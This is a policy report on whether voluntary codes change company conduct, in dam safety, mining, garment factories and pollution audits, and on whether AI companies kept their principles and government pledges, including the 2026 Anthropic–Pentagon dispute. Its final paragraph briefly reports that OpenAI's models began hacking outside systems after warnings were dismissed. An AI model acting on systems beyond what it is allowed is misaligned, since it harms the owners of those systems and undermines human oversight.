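Supporters say the standard has already changed how companies manage dams. Cartwright credits it with making company boards responsible for oversight, bringing in independent reviewers and increasing investment in engineering and monitoring. If this happened as described, companies did change their conduct, and better monitoring could plausibly give people time to escape if a dam fails. Cartwright also warns that conforming to the standard is "not the end point", because a dam changes as a mine adds waste to it.

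Finding out whether the standard saves lives will take a long time, because major collapses are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic failure each year. The 836 facilities would then have an expected 0.4 or so failures over five years. Even if the standard did nothing, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no such failure in that time. Until there is a longer record, the best evidence would come from inspections by engineers who don't work for the dams' owners.

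### Paperwork, revenue and lives

In all four schemes, the strongest evidence is of changes in paperwork, including published payments, diamond certificates, security policies and conformance scores. The evidence on money is weaker but encouraging in places. EITI members appear to attract more investment and aid, and Nigeria recovered some of its missing revenue. There is almost no evidence on whether the schemes reduced violence or deaths. The Kimberley Process excluded killings by governments from its definition of conflict diamonds, the Voluntary Principles do not produce the data needed to detect an effect, and the dam standard is too new to assess.

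Paperwork can still help people who are able to act on it. A pension fund can question a company about a dam that doesn't meet the standard, and a prosecutor can investigate a gap between two payment figures. The EITI accepts that transparency makes a difference only when citizens, journalists and civil society can use the information. In many of the countries where that information matters most, the government can jail or intimidate people who use it.

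## Which conditions made codes matter?

Codes changed conduct most clearly when someone was likely to notice a breach and the offender then stood to lose business. The table compares the main cases on the conditions that might explain their results.

| Scheme | Precision of duties | Source of data | Monitor | Results published for each member or site? | Penalty | Outside pressure | Measured result |
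|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Low | Members' own grades | None | No | Almost none | Public distrust after Bhopal | No faster cuts in emissions; possibly fewer accidents |
| Sullivan Principles | Mixed | Companies' answers, partly audited | Firm paid jointly by signatories | Yes, as grades | Investors sold shares | Very strong | Much more community spending; modest effect on jobs and pay |
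| Gap's code to mid-2016 | High | Inspections, payslips, interviews | Mostly Gap's staff | No | Orders rarely at risk | Campaigns against brands | Failing an audit had no detectable effect |
| Gap's code after mid-2016 | High | As before | As before | No | Loss of Gap's orders | Stronger after Rana Plaza | Failing an audit raised the next score by 11.6 points |
| Bangladesh Accord | High | Engineers' inspections | Inspector independent of companies | Yes | Factories lost all members' orders; brands faced arbitration | Unions and public anger | 84% of hazards repaired in about five years |
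| Bangladesh Alliance | High | Engineers' inspections | Body run by companies | Yes | Factories lost all members' orders | Public anger | 90% of hazards repaired in about five years |
| Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative | High on payments | Governments and companies | Independent administrator and the board | Yes | Suspension or removal | Campaign groups | More disclosure; disputed effect on corruption |
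| Kimberley Process | Narrow definition | Government certificates | Other members | No | Export ban | Campaign groups | No clear effect |
| Voluntary Principles | Low | Companies' reports | Other members | Rarely | Complaint within the scheme | Campaign groups | New policies; effect on violence unknown |
| Mine-waste dam standard | High | Companies' disclosures | Companies, with independent audits planned | Yes | Pressure from investors | Investors | 67% of sites conformed fully; effect on collapses unknown |

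The last column mixes different kinds of result: the repair rates in Bangladesh measure compliance, while the figures for Gap are estimates of an effect. The conditions also tend to occur together, so ten cases can't show how much each one contributed.

Some comparisons still help show which conditions mattered. Gap's code was precise long before 2016, but failing an audit made a difference only once factories could lose orders. Anner credits the Accord's success in Bangladesh partly to its legal force, but the Alliance achieved similar repair rates there without arbitration.

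### When complying pays

A simple model helps explain these results. Following a code costs a company *c*. If the company breaks the code, there is a chance *p* that someone exposes it, and exposure costs it *L* in lost orders, lost investors or fines. Complying may also bring a benefit *b*, such as customers who prefer companies in good standing. The company complies when:

*c* < (*p* × *L*) + *b*

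Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying costs a company 10, exposure would cost it 40 and good standing is worth nothing. The company then saves money by breaking the code if the chance of exposure, *p*, is below 0.25. For example, breaking the code has an expected cost of 4 if *p* is 0.1, and 20 if *p* is 0.5.

A heavier penalty can make up for weak checking, but it may have to be very heavy. With *p* at 0.1, the penalty *L* would have to exceed 100. If *L* is zero, better checking makes no difference, which fits Gap's results before 2016.

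The benefit *b* affects the decision only if the company has to comply to get it. A company that wins as much praise for signing as for complying has no reason to do more than sign. Even buyers that can tell signing from complying may offer only a small reward for compliance. Distelhorst and Locke, in *Does Compliance Pay?*, found that factories that came into compliance with labour and environmental standards received about 4% more in annual orders on average, but many noncompliant factories also kept selling to global buyers.

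Most codes contain several duties, each with its own cost and chance of exposure. Under the Sullivan Principles, investors had made *L* large, but *p* was high only for spending on communities, so managers focused on that.

The model assumes that companies know *p* and *L*, but in practice they have to guess. American companies gave in to pressure over South Africa even though the pressure had little discernible effect on their share prices. The model also leaves out managers who would keep a promise at a loss because they think it is right.

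### When a rival doesn't comply

Competition can make complying more expensive. Suppose two companies have signed the same code, with *p* = 0.5 and *L* = 40 for both. If only one complies, the other can charge less and take customers worth 15 from it. The table shows the sum of one company's costs, expected penalty and any gain or loss from customers switching.

| | Rival complies | Rival breaks the code |
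|---|---|---|
| Company complies | −10 | −25 |
| Company breaks the code | −5 | −20 |

The company is 5 better off if it breaks the code, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both break it and end up at −20, although both would have preferred −10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is how free-riding can ruin a code that every member would like the others to follow. To prevent free-riding, the expected penalty has to exceed 25, which is the 10 a company saves by not complying plus the 15 in customers it takes from its rival. Raising *L* from 40 to 60 would be enough.

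A rival that never signed is harder to deal with, because it risks no penalty and can take the 15 every time. Complying then costs the signatory 25 instead of 10, since it loses the 15 to the rival as well. Because the code is voluntary, the signatory can avoid both losses by leaving, so it makes sense to stay and comply only if good standing is worth more than 25.

This is why it matters how much of an industry a code covers. In Bangladesh, factories that paid for repairs had to compete with others that neither safety scheme covered.

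### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The best evidence on how to improve compliance checks comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The audits are compulsory, but plants chose and paid their own auditors, as companies often do under voluntary codes.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this arrangement had corrupted the audits. Auditors and plants said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting pollution readings they had never taken.

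The system already had safeguards that reformers often recommend. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But an auditor with a reputation for leniency could still expect more business.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system:

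- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution met the standard. The new system made such reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

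About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The researchers think the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the standard. In terms of the model, the trial raised *p* in a place where *L* was already high. Honest audits might achieve much less where nobody acts on the results.

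Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show which of them mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Hiring an outside auditor was not enough, since every plant already had one under the old system.

Worker complaints, like audits, can raise *p*. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) describes an independent complaints system that let garment workers report dangers without fear of reprisal.

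### Codes that work alongside the law

Voluntary promises seem to work better when government inspectors are watching. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

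One of their findings fits the model less well. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that signs under threat may only want the threat to go away, and may lose interest once it does.

ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment, fits the model less easily. It appears to have no penalty for members that fall short, and it accepts companies with poor records. Members don't have to show that they are complying better with the law. But setting up the required management system and having it audited could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, so joining isn't purely symbolic.

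In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certification. In 2000 and 2001, the certified facilities were out of compliance with clean air rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for differences between the facilities, including which kinds tended to get certified, they estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

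Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Some adjustment makes sense, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, and a simple comparison would hide any improvement they made. But part of the method depends on the assumption that a facility's emissions affected its compliance only by making it more likely to join. That assumption is debatable, though the result held when the researchers relaxed it.

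Studies of pollution and energy use have produced mixed results on ISO 14001. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish firms with certified systems and 50 without over 12 years, and found no statistically significant differences in six areas. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) found that wider adoption was associated with lower energy intensity and greenhouse gas emissions.

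If ISO 14001 does improve compliance, the law is probably part of the reason. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the standard's outside audits discourage deliberate cheating, while its management systems help companies that break rules out of ignorance to comply. But government inspectors were also visiting these facilities and could punish violations. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would still work if the law were weaker.

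Numerical targets may also help. Potoski and Prakash cite research on a US government programme named 33/50 for its goals of cutting releases of certain chemicals by 33% and then 50%. Releases of those chemicals fell significantly after companies joined. By contrast, electric utilities that promised to cut emissions under a government climate programme did not cut their carbon dioxide emissions any more than other utilities did.

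### The case for codes without penalties

Supporters of flexible codes think codes do much that this focus on penalties leaves out. Companies that don't know how to comply can learn from a code, and good practice can then spread between companies until it becomes normal, and eventually law.

Seidman describes two ambitious versions of this idea. Fung, O'Rourke and Sabel proposed that monitoring groups compete for the approval of a body such as the World Bank, and that consumers use the groups' reports to compare companies. Competition among both monitors and companies would steadily raise standards. John Ruggie supported the United Nations' Global Compact, in which managers, labour groups and campaigners would work out together how to improve conditions and production.

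There is some evidence that companies learn from codes. Lim and Prakash (2014), in *Voluntary Regulations and Innovation*, studied 79 countries from 1996 to 2009 and found that countries with more participation in ISO 14001 tended to apply for more environmental patents. But innovative countries may have been quicker to adopt the standard.

Lawmakers can also base laws on voluntary codes. Congress, for example, put a code of conduct for American employers into its 1986 sanctions on South Africa. But a voluntary code can delay a law, as critics of the transparency scheme for oil and mining feared.

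Flexibility makes most sense when nobody yet knows which rules would work, because a precise rule written too early may require the wrong thing. Learning can also lower *c*, as when a factory discovers that better planning reduces overtime. Learning is less likely to help when a company understands a duty but doesn't want to pay for it. Clothing brands' codes, for instance, did little for union rights.

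A code meant to help companies learn should therefore become stricter and easier to check as they learn. The Sullivan Principles did become stricter, but largely because of pressure from activists.

### What carries over to AI

Much of this applies to AI companies. Delaying a model to finish its safety tests costs a company money, and it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. A promise to run a particular test before release is easier to check than a promise to act responsibly. The lesson from Gujarat also applies, because an outside tester that depends on an AI company for access and repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

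Because only a few companies build the most capable AI models, a code could cover most of them with a few signatures, whereas the schemes in Bangladesh had to deal with thousands of factories. But having so few companies would also make it harder for customers to punish one that broke the code. Gap could drop a factory and buy its shirts elsewhere, but a business that relies on one of the best models has few alternatives, and the companies that make them may be no more careful.

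AI companies also don't have a dominant buyer that can send in its own auditors, as Gap could with many of its suppliers. They sell to many people and businesses, most of which can't inspect how a model was tested. Chip makers, cloud providers and large investors have more influence, but they generally earn more when AI companies grow. Leaving South Africa cost most companies little, whereas slowing AI development would affect AI companies' main business.

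Some of the harms that AI companies promise to prevent, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, would be rare but extremely severe. Because these harms are rare, a few years without one would be weak evidence that the safeguards work, just as a few years without a collapse are weak evidence that a mining company's dams are safe. A factory's emissions are easier to check because a regulator can measure them every year.

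Severe harms also weaken the threat of punishment, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. In the model, a company worth 40 loses no more from a disaster that does 4,000 of damage than from one that does 40. Punishment after a disaster is therefore not enough, and someone has to find broken promises before they cause harm.

It is difficult to check whether AI companies keep their promises because they keep much of their work secret. In Gujarat, engineers could usually measure a plant's pollution again within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased AI model unless the company gives them access. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details could help attackers or competitors, but it lowers the chance that anyone will discover a broken promise.

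AI also changes much faster than factories do. Gap's auditors usually came back after about a year, and in that time an AI company may have replaced the model an auditor first checked. Safety tests can go out of date just as quickly, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep revising their rules. But a company that is free to revise a rule can also drop it as soon as it becomes expensive.

Governments may not want to impose penalties that slow AI down, because they hope to use it for economic growth and defence. In Zimbabwe, the state's own army had seized the diamond fields, which shows the risk of relying on governments to police something they want. But governments also buy AI, which gives them some of the power that Gap had over its suppliers. To use that power, they would have to be willing to do without a model they wanted.

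## Do AI principles affect decisions inside companies?

In February 2026 the US government used its buying power to pressure Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused. This is one of the few documented cases of an AI company keeping a written limit at a high cost. Most other evidence suggests that principles rarely change decisions unless people with power inside a company, whether executives or large groups of staff, choose to act on them.

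### How a principle could reach a decision

Suppose a company promises that its AI will be fair, and one of its teams is building a tool that ranks job applicants. A review board could reject the plan, or the company could require a fairness test before launch. An engineer could cite the promise when arguing with a manager. The company's usage policy, which customers agree to, could also forbid employers from rejecting applicants based on the tool's score alone.

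| Route | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Review board | Early notice of projects and the power to stop them | The board only advises, or sees a project when it is nearly ready |
| Launch approval | A clear standard for passing | Nobody has defined "fair", and managers won't move the launch date |
| Staff who cite the principle | Protection for people who object | Objecting harms their careers |
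| Usage policy | Some view of what customers do | The company can't detect or stop a breach |

Google's internal AI reviewers have had more effect than its outside advisers. In March 2019 the company announced an external advisory council on AI, then dissolved it about a week later after employees objected to one of the members. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a project to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to, because internal reviewers worried about racial and gender bias. So a review can change a decision, though outsiders can't tell how often this happened at Google.

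### Does reading a code change people's choices?

A principle can guide staff only if knowing about it affects their decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has this effect. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

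Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 short cases, on matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, and for each one picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. In one case, a developer could download company data to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office.

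The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the cases. This held even when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the material.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In one case, 57% of the professionals who saw the code picked the second option, compared with 75% of the others, and even that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the written code added to that message. Participants also said what they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing had no consequences for them. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, but others found no effect.

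News stories may influence developers more than codes do. Nineteen students recognised that one case resembled the scandal over Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests, and none of them said they would build such software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to build it. But students who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

### What gets in the way of responsible-AI staff

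Individual judgement may matter less than the authority to act on it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. These staff found their colleagues friendly and often keen to help, but company leaders rarely gave them the power to require changes.

Product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness test would need, and launch dates usually took priority. One interviewee remembered teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams also tended to ask for advice after they had trained a model, when changing it was expensive. Reviews went better when the product was still an idea.

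Companies rewarded staff for measurable results, such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness is hard to measure. When ethics staff recommended software for measuring it, engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. An intern at one company had to find evidence that making its product less engaging would save more money than it lost, but he never saw any that was strong enough. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

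Some staff got results by not mentioning principles. One woman said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. This can work when an ethical problem is also a fault in the product, but it is less useful when the ethical choice is to delay or abandon the product. Several interviewees described cases where the right answer was not to use AI.

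Objecting could also be risky. One man who had started a company's AI ethics work left the company because he expected to have to become a whistle-blower and saw nothing that would protect him.

Ali and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. The people who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or those with the worst experiences may have been too afraid to talk. The companies are anonymous, so readers can't compare the accounts with what each company had published. The interviews show how a principle can fail to reach a product, but not how often it does. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey with a similar finding, in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that companies did not carry out.

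These accounts describe a subtler kind of decoupling than ignoring a policy, in which a company hires ethics staff and holds reviews but still launches much the same product.

### Google's promise on weapons

Military work is a good test of AI principles because the contracts are large, some of the promises are specific, and several of the disputes became public.

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. News that Google was helping came out in March 2018. Within weeks more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and publish a policy against building military technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract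 when it ran out in 2019.

Pichai published Google's AI principles six days later. The company promised not to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google had already decided to leave Maven, so the principles can't explain that decision. The staff protest probably led to both the departure and the principles.

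The principles may have affected what Google did next. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the government certifications it needed, and many people expected Amazon to win, so the principles may have given Google a respectable reason to leave a competition it was likely to lose. Two months later the company said it would hold off selling general-purpose facial recognition, which its rivals were already selling. This is better evidence that the principles had an effect, because Google was giving up a market it could have entered.

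Google then moved back towards military and security work. In 2021 it and Amazon won a cloud contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion, and in 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud programme. Google could argue that neither contract broke its promise, since it was selling general computing services and not weapons. Some employees disagreed about the Israeli contract and staged sit-ins in April 2024, after which Google fired about 50 people.

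On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Google replaced the pledges with promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. It is much harder to check whether the company keeps these promises.

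Five months later the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of these deals that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google might have justified signing even under its old pledge, since general-purpose AI isn't mainly intended to injure people, but its staff could have cited a specific promise when objecting to the deal.

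### How OpenAI and Meta relaxed their bans

OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it replaced the ban with a narrower rule against using them to harm people or develop weapons. By the end of that year, it was working with Anduril, an American defence company, on protection against drones.

Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, also banned military use. In November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with links to the army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes despite the ban. Meta could not take back a model that people had already downloaded, so it had little power to enforce its usage policy.

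Neither company had to break its own rule to take on defence work, because each simply changed the rule.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

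In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to carry out such warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated how AI would affect surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. It was hard to reconcile treating Claude as a danger to national security with treating it as essential.

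Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Several agencies cut off access within days. One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It made that forecast while seeking the court's protection, and the judge blocked the measures in March, before the forecast could be tested.

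The Pentagon replaced Claude anyway. It was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief said the change was complete and had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies the Pentagon with software, so he had a reason to play down any disruption.

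### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had failed to give the company a hearing first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk in the older, narrower law. As evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage, Lin cited an email that a senior Pentagon official sent to Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, which described the two sides as "very close" to a deal.

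Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. In an earlier ruling, which Tom's Hardware quoted, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on the other law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy. They thought the company could train its own restrictions into each new version of Claude, and that its good intentions made no difference under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic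 would face the same threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

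If the September ruling stands, a company that writes limits into its government contracts risks losing the contract and being given a damaging label. This gives AI companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

### Claude and targeting

Critics argue that Anthropic's limits still allowed it to help the military kill people. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in warfare at Cambridge, told The Intercept that under the Pentagon contracts, engineers were "working in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google had left, was reportedly running Claude when it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Amodei responded in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web.

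If so, Anthropic didn't break its promise, because it had ruled out autonomous warfare, not all targeting. Amodei had said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. But a person who approves hundreds of targets a day may do little more than accept the software's suggestions. A ban on autonomous warfare means less if nobody specifies how much judgement that person has to use.

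Anthropic also could not check whether the military was respecting its limits. The district court found that these limits were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see what the military asked Claude to do. After one of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the Pentagon cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. It did so even though Amodei had told officials that Anthropic did not object to the use.

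### Did the written limits make a difference?

| Decision | Staff | Customers | Rivals | Role of the written principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Maven, 2018 | Thousands protested | The Pentagon wanted the work | Could take over the work | None; Google wrote it afterwards |
| OpenAI and Meta relax their bans, 2024 | Little public protest | Defence agencies wanted access | Were seeking the same customers | Did not prevent the change |
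| Google drops its pledge, 2025 | Had lost influence | Governments were buying more AI | Google cited global competition | Did not prevent the change |
| Anthropic keeps two limits, 2026 | Rivals' employees supported it in court | The Pentagon punished it | Replaced it | Gave the two sides specific terms to dispute |

Staff had the most influence at Google in 2018, when thousands objected to a single contract and the company was competing hard for engineers. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

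Rivals made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Altman said the deal reflected similar principles, against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because many of the contract records that Biddle describes are heavily redacted.

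The government's power as a customer also had limits, because boycotting a supplier is harder when the buyer wants its next product. In April, while the government was fighting Anthropic in court, officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity.

Anthropic would probably have refused the Pentagon even without a written policy. The people who defended its limits also ran the company, and Amodei based his argument mainly on Claude's reliability and the company's purpose. Google's pledge on weapons was broader than Anthropic's, but Google dropped it without a public ultimatum from any government. Both companies' decisions depended more on what their leaders wanted and thought they could risk than on the wording of their policies.

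Putting the limits in a contract had some effect in itself, because the Pentagon had to ask for their removal and Anthropic had to agree or refuse. With only a general principle on its website, Anthropic could have signed the new contract and left it open to dispute whether it had conceded anything.

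## Have AI companies kept their promises to governments?

AI companies have generally kept their promises to governments when doing so took little effort or helped their business. When promises were harder to keep, companies have usually published too little for outsiders to tell whether they kept them. The table compares the three main pledges that leading companies have signed since 2023.

| Pledge | Companies | Dates for results | Who checks | Penalty |
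|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | 16 by July 2024 | None | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16, later 20 | February 2025, for safety frameworks | Nobody | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | 6 | None at first; later December 2026 and January 2027 | Auditors that the companies hire | None stated |

Unlike limits written into a contract, these are pledges that a company can abandon without asking anyone.

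### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Companies were supposed to follow the three-page commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Donald Trump later rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

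The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. On a literal reading, a company whose models never passed that threshold had committed to almost nothing. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of whether companies kept these promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to let outsiders report flaws became two indicators: whether the company offered rewards for finding weaknesses in its AI, and whether its existing reward scheme covered AI systems. The researchers then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024, using only documents the companies had published.

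Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so many of these judgements were debatable. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. For instance, the White House never explained what a company had to do to "protect children".

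| Commitment | What companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts look for dangerous behaviour in models | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Guard the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
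| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, privacy and protecting children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

The companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

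Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other signatories averaged 40.7%. The two comparisons are nearly the same because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other company in the July group, scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to explain the higher scores. Forum members also had a small scoring advantage, because belonging to the Forum was the main way to earn one of the information-sharing points.

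Wang and colleagues report an average score for model-weight security of 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir scores zero in the text but full marks in the score tables. The 17% figure is consistent with their statement that 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Correcting the tables would lower the overall average by less than one percentage point.

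Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every type of risk the White House had listed, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

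### What the scores leave out

A company can score low on a promise it kept if it didn't publish the evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to do so. But missing evidence is unlikely to explain the low scores on third-party reporting, because rewards for finding flaws work only if people know about them. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and most of them probably offered no such rewards for their AI systems.

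Half of the 16 companies did not make models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to watermark, but they received all four points for watermarking. Without that commitment, the average score falls from 53% to 47%. The scoring was also unfair to companies that mostly used other people's models, because they lost points for not describing how they secured their own models.

The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. But Meta got no point for its claim that publishing information about its models met the promise to share information, and Salesforce got none for a reward scheme that did not clearly cover AI.

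Good disclosure also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In September 2026, nearly two years after the period in which OpenAI earned the highest score, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's models began hacking outside systems months after the executives dismissed those warnings. Researchers who read only what companies publish would be unlikely to discover ignored warnings like these.

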